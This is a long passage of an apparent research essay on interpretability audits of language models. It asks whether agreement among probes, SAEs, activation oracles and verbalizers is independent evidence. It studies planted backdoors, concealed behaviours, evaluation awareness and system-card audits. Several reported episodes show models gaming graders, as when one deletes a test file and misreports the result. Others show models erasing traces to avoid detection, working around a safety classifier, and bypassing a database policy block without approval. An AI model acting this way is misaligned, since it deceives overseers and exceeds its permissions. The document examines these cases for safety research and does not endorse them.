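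These results are fairly reassuring when two properties are only moderately correlated in the examples. The danger is greatest when they almost always occur together. Other researchers' SAEs, trained on ordinary text, also did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences. An auditor can therefore pair a probe with a public dictionary that wasn't trained on the probe's examples, which removes one possible source of shared error.

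Most features correlated with only one of the four concepts, but when Mueller and colleagues steered the model with the top feature for one concept, other concepts often changed too. A probe and a feature could therefore agree on which sentences are positive, and pass Campbell and Fiske's checks against the other three concepts, even though the feature affects much more than the concept it is labelled with. Correlations between readings cannot detect this broader effect, because it appears only when someone intervenes on the model. The sentences were simple and the larger model had about two billion parameters, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in current models.

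### Findings in networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It replaces the learned weights of BERT, an early language model, with random ones and collects activations for 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a simple probe predicts sentiment better than chance.

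The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe, however, succeeds because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so it can learn from its labelled examples which scrambled patterns go with praise. The network hasn't learned anything about sentiment, and all the relevant knowledge comes from the labels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites earlier reports that SAEs found seemingly meaningful features in random networks, and that intervention-based methods found explanations in them. A probe and a dictionary could therefore both indicate that a network represents sentiment when their agreement comes only from the input text.

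The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and count only what the trained network adds. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise one part of the network, or use a half-trained version, to help identify where a result comes from. Findings that remain after these comparisons are much better evidence, so the salmon example is not a reason to reject probes altogether.

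Random copies can't settle every dispute, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Networks often have more than one route to the same output. If a researcher removes one route and another compensates, the output stays the same and the first route looks unused. Some of the probe-only features that Tiwari and colleagues removed may have seemed unimportant for this reason.

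### Explainers that begin as copies

An activation oracle and the model it describes are usually the same chat model with different adapters, which are small sets of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Starting from a copy probably makes the activations easier for the oracle to interpret, but the oracle also learns from those activations what to leave out of its descriptions.

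Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from these copies. On the models trained most thoroughly to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The researchers had expected the opposite, that each oracle would become a specialist in its own model's secret.

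The 23-point drop from 94% to 71% is a general loss of skill, while the further 36-point drop is specific to the word. On a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse.

A probe trained on the oracle's activations could still identify the missing word far more often than the one time in five expected from guessing. When the researchers removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the word became more likely again. The oracle may have learned not to use the secret because it was present in the training activations whatever the right answer was, and so didn't help in answering.

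If that explanation is right, a developer who audits its own model with an oracle trained on that model would be training the oracle to overlook whatever is always present there. Several oracles trained on the same model would probably share the gap, so their agreement would be weak evidence. The experiment is small, though, with one model and five words, and the gap was much narrower for models trained to refuse questions about the secret. It also supports using different methods together, since a probe could find what the oracle failed to report.

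### How confident an oracle should be

An oracle's answer comes with no sign of how reliable it is. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways to add one, using four oracles. Each method had 6,000 cases per oracle, from 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the model under study and three phrasings of the question to the oracle.

Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC ran from 0.40 to 0.53, which is roughly chance or worse. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to chat models' tendency to express high confidence whatever the question. Oracles built from the same chat models are likely to share this tendency, so an auditor shouldn't take high confidence from several of them as evidence that they are reliable.

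Repeating the question worked better. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers and used the share that gave the most common word as the confidence score. At the default setting, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.89. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 6 to 18 percentage points, and tuning the randomness of the sampling on five known secret words reduced it. Agreement among samples from one oracle measures reliability in Campbell and Fiske's sense, and here it also helped predict whether the answer was correct.

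The best results came from giving the oracle a list of the 20 possible words. The researchers computed the probability pᵢ of each word as the answer, chose the highest, and set

confidence = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀)

Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and the AUROC was at least 0.92 for every oracle. In free text, the oracles had often written "secret" or "password" instead of a word on the list. In a third to a half of those cases, they chose the right word when given the list. Oracles therefore have more information than their ordinary answers suggest, which is a good reason to use them more carefully rather than give them up.

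In an audit, however, the list can leave out the true concept. Because the confidences always add up to 1, the method will then pick another concept, possibly with high confidence. If a team uses one list of suspicions to train probes, pick dictionary features and question an oracle, all three methods will miss any concept that nobody on the team thought of.

### Restating the input

An explainer can also give a correct description that adds no information about the model. In text inversion, it restates the text the model was processing instead of reading the model's state. Training encourages this because oracles learn to recover nearby words, and a description of the source text helps an NLA's reconstructor.

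Suppose a model receives a multiple-choice question. An oracle answers that the model is taking an exam, an NLA produces a similar description, and a feature labelled "exam questions" is active. All three may have picked up only the layout of the prompt. If so, an analyst who treats them as three separate signs that the model believes it is being tested is counting the same evidence three times.

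The best defence against this objection comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned copies of four models to conceal one of three words (moon, ship or snow) and applied NLAs trained on the original models. The copies of each model processed the same text, which contained none of the three words. The NLAs' explanations contained a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

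That means text inversion can't fully explain what NLAs do, but they may still mostly restate the text in other settings. The same study examined prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material a model is processing. Explanations at positions inside the hidden instruction described the attack 13 to 66 times as often as explanations elsewhere. This helps locate an attack, but an explainer that only restated the text would produce the same pattern.

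### A comparison with the transcript alone

If a reader adds information about a model, people should make better predictions with the reader and the transcript than with the transcript alone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this for oracles, NLAs and SAEs in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Karvonen also led the original work on activation oracles.

The CHIVE pipeline looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users' messages, then edits the messages to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers it could return in 26 of 30 replies. When the pipeline renamed max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the names had caused it.

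The researchers turned each such experiment into a question. A predictor, also a language model, was given the transcript and a description of an edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some predictors could also use one of the three tools up to five times. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B.

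| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and Gemini did clearly worse with the NLA and the SAE. More consultations didn't help Opus 4.8, and neither did reading more positions or an overnight search for better instructions. A second model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result.

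The three tools did change individual predictions, and although they were built differently, each made Opus 4.8 more likely to miss a real cause. When a tool changed Opus 4.8's verdict on an edit that mattered, the new verdict was "no effect" in 67% of cases for the oracle, 76% for the SAE and 82% for the NLA. The NLA cut accuracy on such edits from 73% to 63%, and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference. The totals don't establish that the tools failed on the same questions, but an auditor could easily have mistaken their shared bias for convergence.

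This probably happens because the tools describe what is present but seldom describe how one thing leads to another. For 479 edits that changed the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues searched the NLA's explanations for a direct statement of the cause. They found such a statement for three of the edits. Weaker clues were common but added almost nothing to what was visible in the transcript.

Some explanations were misleading. Gemma once looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanation mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the explanation, the predictor had identified where else the name appeared and leaned towards the right answer.

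The researchers also examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The NLA may still have helped to choose between possible explanations, but the older models could often produce the same ones without it.

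All three tools had done well in earlier experiments on models with planted secrets. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as the word "moon" when the topic is cooking. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. Success on models with planted secrets may therefore be weak evidence of success on natural ones.

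A post that accompanies the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, argues that the tools should be most useful where nobody can edit prompts and observe the results. The study's test favours people who can, because the researchers obtained the right answers that way. But to find out whether a model refrained from killing someone only because it suspected a test, for example, a researcher would need a convincing scenario in which it could kill someone, which is very hard to build. The post still treats causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive evidence until the tools pass a test like the study's.

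The experiment suggests that an auditor shouldn't count a reader as a second source when it only confirms what the transcript already implies. A reader's evidence is worth more when it reports something that a person would not have guessed from the transcript and that a later experiment confirms.

### The same labeller and grader

Language models label dictionary features, write examples for probes and judge whether an explainer's answer is right. If the same model does several of these jobs, its misunderstandings can appear in both the readings and their grades.

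In Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues' study, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each NLA explanation and answered a fixed question about whether it described the threat. In one set of transcripts, the prompt told the model to protect an access code and attackers tried to make it misbehave. Explanations of a model simply following its instructions also got a yes, so the judge counted the explanations at 68% to 86% of positions as describing the threat, and positions inside the attack scored lower than the rest. This happened with the NLAs of all four models, so their agreement came from the wording of the question.

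CHIVE also relies heavily on Claude models. Opus 4.6 finds and investigates the behaviour, Sonnet 4.6 decides which replies show it, and Opus 4.8 selects the experiments and makes the main predictions. As precautions, the researchers had Sonnet describe each edit without being shown its effect, and judge replies to the original and edited prompts by the same question, so that an error affecting both equally cancels out. GPT-5.5 and Gemini, from other companies, scored about as well as Opus 4.8 from the transcript alone, which is good evidence that Opus 4.8 gained little from tendencies it shares with the other Claude models.

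The same precautions matter when the labels become training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses 5,073 edits from a version of this pipeline, and Claude models again did all the grading. Only 1,753 passed a filter on the size of the measured effect. A reader trained on such data could learn Claude's mistakes, and so make the same ones as any other reader that Claude has labelled or graded.

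### Is trained self-report a separate witness?

Ordinary self-report differs from the other readers because it uses the whole model, but a model may answer badly or not at all. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to answer better. They made several hundred versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known planted behaviour such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour:

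loss = −average of log p(bᵢ | question, M + Δᵢ + A)

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the set of weights that plants behaviour i, bᵢ is a description of that behaviour, and A is the adapter. Only A changes during training, and the same A has to work for every version of the model. A second training stage rewards accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

The adapter did well on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours they were trained not to admit. An investigating agent with the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses for 59% of the models on average. The agent scored 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. None of the AuditBench models resembled those the adapter had learned from, so it hadn't just memorised answers.

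It is reasonable to think of the adapter as a probe that writes sentences. Like a probe, it learns from labelled examples, but its labels are descriptions instead of yes or no. Much of its effect remains even when it is very small. On the smaller Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A minimal adapter at one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance.

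Like probes, the adapter also gives false positives, and it tends to report the trained behaviours in models that have none of them. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that did not. In one set of comparisons, including harmless behaviours in the training set lowered the rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because training biased the adapter towards harmless answers.

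Shenoy and colleagues interpret the small adapters differently. They argue that if so slight a change is enough, the model must already have the information and only need help expressing it. Accuracy with an adapter also rose with model size, from 37.7% to 77.3% across three Qwen3 models, while the same models without an adapter stayed below 10%. The results fit both interpretations, since a probe also relies on information already in the model.

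Comparing models can help show whether a model has privileged access to its own state. If it does, training it to predict its own behaviour should work better than training a different model on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 23,944 CHIVE examples for each. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. An earlier study with the same two models had found an advantage for the model itself on a narrower task, so the question remains open. Shenoy and colleagues didn't run this comparison on their adapters and don't claim that the adapters introspect in this strict sense.

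The adapters may also share a weakness with oracles. When Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour to a model after training the adapter, the adapter reported it 22% to 26% of the time, depending on the behaviour. When the behaviour was in the model throughout the adapter's training, the rate was 8% to 10%. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles likewise failed to identify a word that was present throughout their training. Both experiments are small and measure different things, but they suggest that readers trained on a model may miss traits it had throughout that training. Those could include the traits a developer auditing the model most needs to find.

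A trained self-report is still more than a copy of an ordinary probe, because it draws on every layer, so it doesn't depend on an auditor's choice of layer, and it can name behaviours that nobody listed in advance. Its agreement with a probe is stronger evidence if the two learned from different planted models and different graders checked them.

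## How audits of frontier models have used agreement and disagreement

Auditors of a new model have to explain behaviour that nobody planted, so they have no known answer to check the readers against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes such an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The researchers examined episodes of bad behaviour from training and internal use with SAE features, emotion probes and a verbalizer, the half of an NLA that turns an activation into text. The SAE read one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Most of the episodes came from early versions, so they may not be typical of the final model.

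Anthropic acknowledges that the verbalizer can invent details. Anthropic's working rule was to treat a concept as present in the activations if the verbalizer's explanations mentioned it consistently, especially at several token positions.

### Features and explanations that agreed

In one session, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing its source, and widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious.

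No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became active, and an explanation read "I cannot undo seeing this information". This change is good evidence, because a method that responded to the whole transcript as suspicious would have flagged the search too. The agreement about the confidence interval is weaker evidence. Features for avoiding suspicion were active and the explanations described plausible deniability, but the model had already written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so both methods may have just restated the text.

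In another session, the model got around a file restriction with a method that erased its own traces. It wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup, and an explanation included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Both readings contradict the model's stated reason. The model had also called its plan "sneaky", so these readings weren't the only grounds for suspicion.

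A third episode was less clear. A safety classifier blocked something the model was writing, and the model planned a workaround. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. The explanations presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic considered the two readings compatible because the features tracked that the model was bypassing a check, and the explanations reflected the model's view that doing so was acceptable.

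That is plausible, because bypassing a check and believing it is wrong to do so are different concepts. But the researchers reconciled the readings after seeing both, and explanations that mentioned guilt would also have counted as agreement. An auditor can guard against this by writing down, before using the second reader, which results would count against the first.

### The deleted test file

Two training episodes involved a grader, the program or model that scores an answer during training. In one, the instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The explanations at those tokens described both a "compliance marker" aimed at possible checkers and a trick to hide intent. The model never mentioned a grader in its output.

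In the other episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion. The explanations described reasoning about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, including worry about being "penalized for deleting tests" just after the deletion. SAE features for self-aware rule-breaking and for illegal or harmful actions were active, but the researchers found no feature that indicated awareness of a grader.

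Anthropic was inclined to trust the explanations because they mentioned grading at so many tokens, and it suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader had affected the model's output in either episode. Even if the explanations are correct about what the model represented, they don't establish why it deleted the file.

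Whether the explanations deserve more trust depends on how likely the SAE was to detect a grader concept if one was there. Suppose the chance that the model represented a grader was 50% before anyone used a reader, and that explanations like these appear 60% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The explanations alone raise the probability to 86%. If the SAE has no feature for graders, its result changes almost nothing. Now suppose it has one that is active 80% of the time when the concept is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. An inactive feature then gives

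odds = (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.95) = 1.26

which is a probability of 56%. The same disagreement can therefore leave the auditor fairly confident or nearly back at the starting point.

An auditor can find out which case applies by running the SAE on texts in which the model openly discusses a grader. If no feature responds, Anthropic's explanation is probably right. If a feature responds to these texts but was inactive during the deletion, the disagreement is evidence against the verbalizer. Anthropic had already used contrasting examples to find features for evaluation awareness and for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Both concepts are close to grader awareness, so the dictionary partly covered this area. But the feature that best matches a concept can still match it poorly, and Anthropic did not report how those features behaved during the deletion.

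The 10% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nearby tokens share most of their context, so many mentions of grading could repeat one mistake. Agreement among them is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to validity. The system prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from making the failing tests pass, so the verbalizer could have been restating the prompt when it mentioned grading.

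Runs of the same task in which the model left the test files alone would provide a baseline. If the explanations also mention grading at 10% of tokens in those runs, the figure has little to do with the deletion. The worry about a penalty is a better reason to trust the verbalizer than the overall rate, because it is more specific and appeared at the right moment.

### Explanations that are supported and false

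Readers can also judge the verbalizer by its record on other texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and SAE features. They also found that the explanations made false claims about the source text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce.

Both findings can hold because features tend to be broader than the claims they are compared with. For a text about Korean royal records, an explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source not mentioned in the text. A feature for Korean history would support that claim just as much as a correct one. Agreement with an SAE is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation's theme than for its details. In the macro episode, an SAE might confirm that the model represented some kind of checking, but it would hardly confirm the explanation that "the grader likely checks Open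 XML restrictions".

To learn which claims are more reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims from explanations and check them against the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. A claim was more likely to be true if it reappeared in the explanations of nearby tokens. On average, deleting true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging a single claim.

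These results give some support to Anthropic's rule about repetition, but they only cover claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what a model is thinking may follow a different pattern, particularly if the same misleading cue stays in the context throughout.

The NLA's record is better where the researchers found independent evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it, and seldom mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples. These examples are stronger support than a matching SAE feature would be, because training files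 don't depend on the activations, the layer or anyone's labels, and because the search could easily have found nothing.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, and found that the earlier answer had influenced the output more than the tool's result had. The graph still depends on an SAE, but it tests a claim about influence instead of comparing two descriptions.

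### A planted model whose root cause only one reader found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested both readers on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, from invented documents about an Oxford study. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

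An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different combinations of tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just find the habits. The SAE and the NLA were both trained on ordinary text that did not include the invented documents.

The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself, and it did not reliably help the agent. With the NLA, the agent could find the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data. Some of the NLA's explanations described a habit as a known reward-model bias, and some mentioned the Oxford study. An auditor who accepted only findings from both tools would have kept the list of habits but discarded their cause.

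The NLA's advantage had limits. The NLA did not help the agent find significantly more habits, and the agent did well without it when it could search the documents from the first stage of training. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that the researchers had extended to credit evidence from a model's internals. They adjusted the rubric on 22 reports they had graded by hand, then left it fixed.

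The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. The output of NLAs trained two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Earlier research had found features for reward-model bias at the shallower layer and none at later ones, so the two methods agree on where the concept can be found.

The NLA began as a copy of the planted model, so its weights contained information about the Oxford study, and it might have recalled the study instead of reading it from the activations. But if recall were the whole explanation, an NLA that started from the same copy and read a later layer should also have produced output about reward models. It did not, so the activations probably contributed.

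For the deleted test file, results from the planted model support Anthropic's suspicion that an SAE can miss a concept related to grading that a verbalizer finds. They also suggest a different cause, the layer the SAE was applied to. The SAE for Mythos Preview read activations about two thirds of the way through the model, roughly the depth at which reward models stopped appearing in the readings of the planted model. If the layer was the problem, a larger SAE at that layer wouldn't fix it. Running the SAE and the verbalizer at the same layer, for several layers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

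### Selecting the cases where two readers agree

The methods for detecting evaluation awareness disagreed across a set of transcripts. Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the start of the model's turns in simulated audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. It classed 7.6% of turns as showing evaluation awareness, which the model's output usually didn't mention, and another 9.4% as ambiguous. A probe built from contrasting prompts was noisy and correlated only weakly with these judgments.

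Anthropic was more confident that the awareness was real when the verbalizer and the probe both clearly flagged the same transcript. It gave four examples that the verbalizer had flagged and whose probe scores were in the top 5%. In one, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium. In its reasoning, the model treated the danger as real, but one of the verbalizer's explanations described a "safety evaluation context".

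Four examples can't establish that the methods support each other. If the methods were unrelated, 5% of the turns the verbalizer flagged would fall in the probe's top 5% by chance. Out of 10,000 turns, the verbalizer would flag about 760, and 38 of those would also be in the probe's top 5%. An auditor needs to know how many turns both methods actually flagged to compare with that baseline. The uranium scenario is also implausible enough that a reader could call it a test from the text alone.

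Ordinary use provides a more convincing comparison. In 465 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, the verbalizer indicated evaluation awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. Anthropic cautions that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes.

### Self-report, behaviour and emotion probes

Anthropic also assessed the model's welfare, meaning how well it is faring if it has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic is deeply uncertain whether it has any. The assessment compared the model's self-reports, its behavior, and the readings of emotion probes on its activations. These probes use directions derived from stories in which characters feel a particular emotion.

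In automated interviews about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, the model rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43.2% of answers and mildly positive in 33.8%. Stronger ratings were rare. The probe results were broadly consistent with these ratings. The average sadness score, measured relative to plain factual questions, was 0.014 just before the model answered questions about its circumstances and 0.043 when a user expressed mild distress. Earlier models did not show such a clear gap between the two.

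The gap appears to come from how Mythos Preview represents its own situation, rather than from a stronger reaction to distressed users. Anthropic checked this by comparing joy scores for questions about the model itself with those for demanding tasks. The scores were about equal for Mythos Preview, while earlier models scored lower on questions about themselves than on the tasks.

A closer comparison used the model's answers to 450 questions about its circumstances. A language model judged the emotion expressed in each answer, and the probes measured emotion in the activations. The correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is. Even at 0.46, one score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Some agreement is expected because the judge and the probes worked from the same answers, so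 even a probe that responded only to emotional words would correlate with the judge.

Sometimes the probes detected negative emotion where the judge did not. In one answer, the model described "something that functions like resistance" and added that it was not exactly distress. The judge gave this a low score for expressed emotion, but the probe score for depression was two standard deviations above its average. Anthropic found that in most such cases, the model described an emotion without expressing it.

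The researchers then looked at SAE features on answers with high negative scores. Features for faking and hiding emotions were sometimes active, but they clustered around phrases such as "performing contentment". Anthropic concluded that these features did not obviously indicate anything beyond the text. That seems reasonable, but the same objection applies to the deleted test file, where the prompt mentioned reward and Anthropic still trusted the explanations about grading. In both cases an auditor needs to know whether the words alone would produce the same reading without the internal state.

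The behavioural evidence was mixed. Anthropic offered models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and had them carry out the one they preferred. Preference correlated with arousal, or emotional intensity, in all four models, at 0.35 to 0.43. Its correlation with valence, or how positive the emotion is, ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic interpreted this as greater engagement with preferred tasks, not necessarily positive feeling. But it also cited a correlation between preferences and emotions "such as valence" as a reason to trust the model's self-reports somewhat more. The valence correlations, which were at most 0.22, give that claim little support.

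An outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, compared Mythos Preview's stated preferences with its choices. Among harmless tasks, the model's reports only weakly predicted what it chose to do. It tended to say that it preferred complex and creative tasks, but did not choose them over simple and concrete ones. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the model's choices correlated with task difficulty more strongly than those of any other model tested. Both results could be correct, because Eleos worked with two earlier versions of the model and may have used different tasks. But the difference does not fit well with Anthropic's view that Eleos largely corroborated its findings.

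The three kinds of evidence may also agree because training shaped all of them. Eleos found that the model's behaviour and reports closely reflected part of Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses in training to describe the character it wants Claude to have. In 83% of Anthropic's interviews, the model itself raised the concern that its reports were unreliable because they came from training. If training makes a model talk and act calmly, the activations that produce those answers may look calm too. Anthropic treats agreement between the three as only "modest evidence" that they track something real, which seems about right.

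### Different readers for different episodes

Auditors can only check whether readers agree about an episode if they apply all of them to it. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that Anthropic did not report emotion probes and SAE features together for some of the most important behaviour. The table, adapted from Peiris, shows which readers Anthropic reported results for.

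| Behaviour | Emotion probes | SAE features | Verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concealment, in two sessions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated failure followed by a shortcut | Yes | No | No |

This matters because the emotion results differ between behaviours. Before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, representations of positive emotions were more active than usual and those of negative emotions were less active. Before some shortcuts, activity along a "desperate" direction rose. Peiris considers two explanations. Representations of emotions might drive the model's behaviour, or the model might represent its situation, such as running out of options, and the probes might detect only the part of that representation that people describe in emotional words.

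In one of the failure episodes, the model had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The desperation score rose as its attempts failed and fell when it settled for a trivial version of the problem. Scores for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented a wrong final proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction with a wrong answer is odd if the probes track emotions, but makes sense if they track the change from being stuck to having a way forward.

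That argument is weaker than it appears, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris also objects that the emotional explanation is hard to falsify, because each kind of behaviour could involve a different emotion. The situational explanation has a similar problem, because you can describe almost any episode as a change of situation.

The tests that Peiris proposes are more useful. If the emotion probes stayed flat during the concealment sessions while the SAE features for concealment were active, a monitor based on emotions would probably miss concealment. But convergent validity requires two measurements of the same concept, and desperation and concealment are different concepts, so this result would not mean that either the probes or the features had failed.

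Peiris also suggests using the SAE on the failure episodes to check whether features for reward hacking become active before the desperation score rises. If they do, desperation is less likely to be the cause. Even then, the text could cause errors in both readers. In one of those episodes, a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row, and the model wrote "This is getting desperate" in its own code. Peiris notes that Anthropic used both readers on the model's answers about its circumstances, so it could have combined them elsewhere, and may have done so without publishing the results.

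### One reader and an automated investigator

Anthropic's later audits have not always used more readers. For Claude Opus 4.6, released before Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried activation oracles (its name then for the verbalizer), attribution graphs and SAE features. The section on the model's internals in Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports only NLA results.

For that audit, behavioural monitors first selected transcripts that looked concerning. An investigator based on Claude then searched the NLA's explanations for places where they conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or included something the model had not expressed. Claude grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed the results. The most common themes included awareness of a grader, awareness that an action was destructive, and awareness that a statement was invented.

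This can find things an auditor would not think to look for. But when an explanation contains more than the model expressed, the extra content could be a real hidden thought or something the NLA made up, and the investigator's instructions cover both possibilities. The NLA, the investigator and the grouping all relied on Claude models, so their errors may not be independent. Since the transcripts came from monitors that look for trouble, the themes don't show how common such thoughts are in general.

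In one example, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report left out the note. At the same point, the NLA's explanations included "the grader likely won't care". The missing note is evidence of a problem even if the NLA is wrong. But the NLA is the only evidence that the model was considering a grader, because neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one.

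Another example is harder to interpret. A policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the task back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the explanations indicated that the user had already approved, but the transcript contains no approval. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model believed it had permission.

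The NLA could equally have invented the approval, since false claims about the context are its best-documented error. The model's behaviour doesn't show whether it believed it had approval, because the model might have gone ahead knowing that it lacked permission. A probe trained on conversations with and without user approval would give a second reading that doesn't depend on the NLA's wording. An auditor could also run the NLA on attempts at the same task in which the model stopped and asked. If the explanations mention approval there too, they are probably not describing what the model believed.

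## Whether one false concept could satisfy every reader in principle

Even if a probe for user approval had agreed with the NLA about Opus 5's workaround, both could have been wrong about what the model was acting on. More generally, every reader could report a concept B across inputs while the model's behaviour depends on a different concept A.

"Depends on A" means that the behaviour would change if A changed and B stayed the same, but would not change if B changed and A stayed the same. "Across inputs" must include inputs where A and B differ, because no reading can separate them if they always occur together. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They argue that evidence about a model only narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses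 that the interactions so far cannot tell apart.

Readers can be wrong about A in three ways. The example in the table is a model that takes more care whenever someone will score its output, whether in a test, in training or on a customer's rating form.

| What happens to A | What the readers report | Evidence that would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| It goes unreported | Nothing about tests or scoring | Any reader that detects it |
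| B appears in its place | "The user is an expert", because scored tasks often use expert wording | Expert users whose requests nobody scores |
| It has no human equivalent | "This is a test", the nearest label | Rating forms, where the label is wrong but the model still takes care |

### Dimensions that no reader covers
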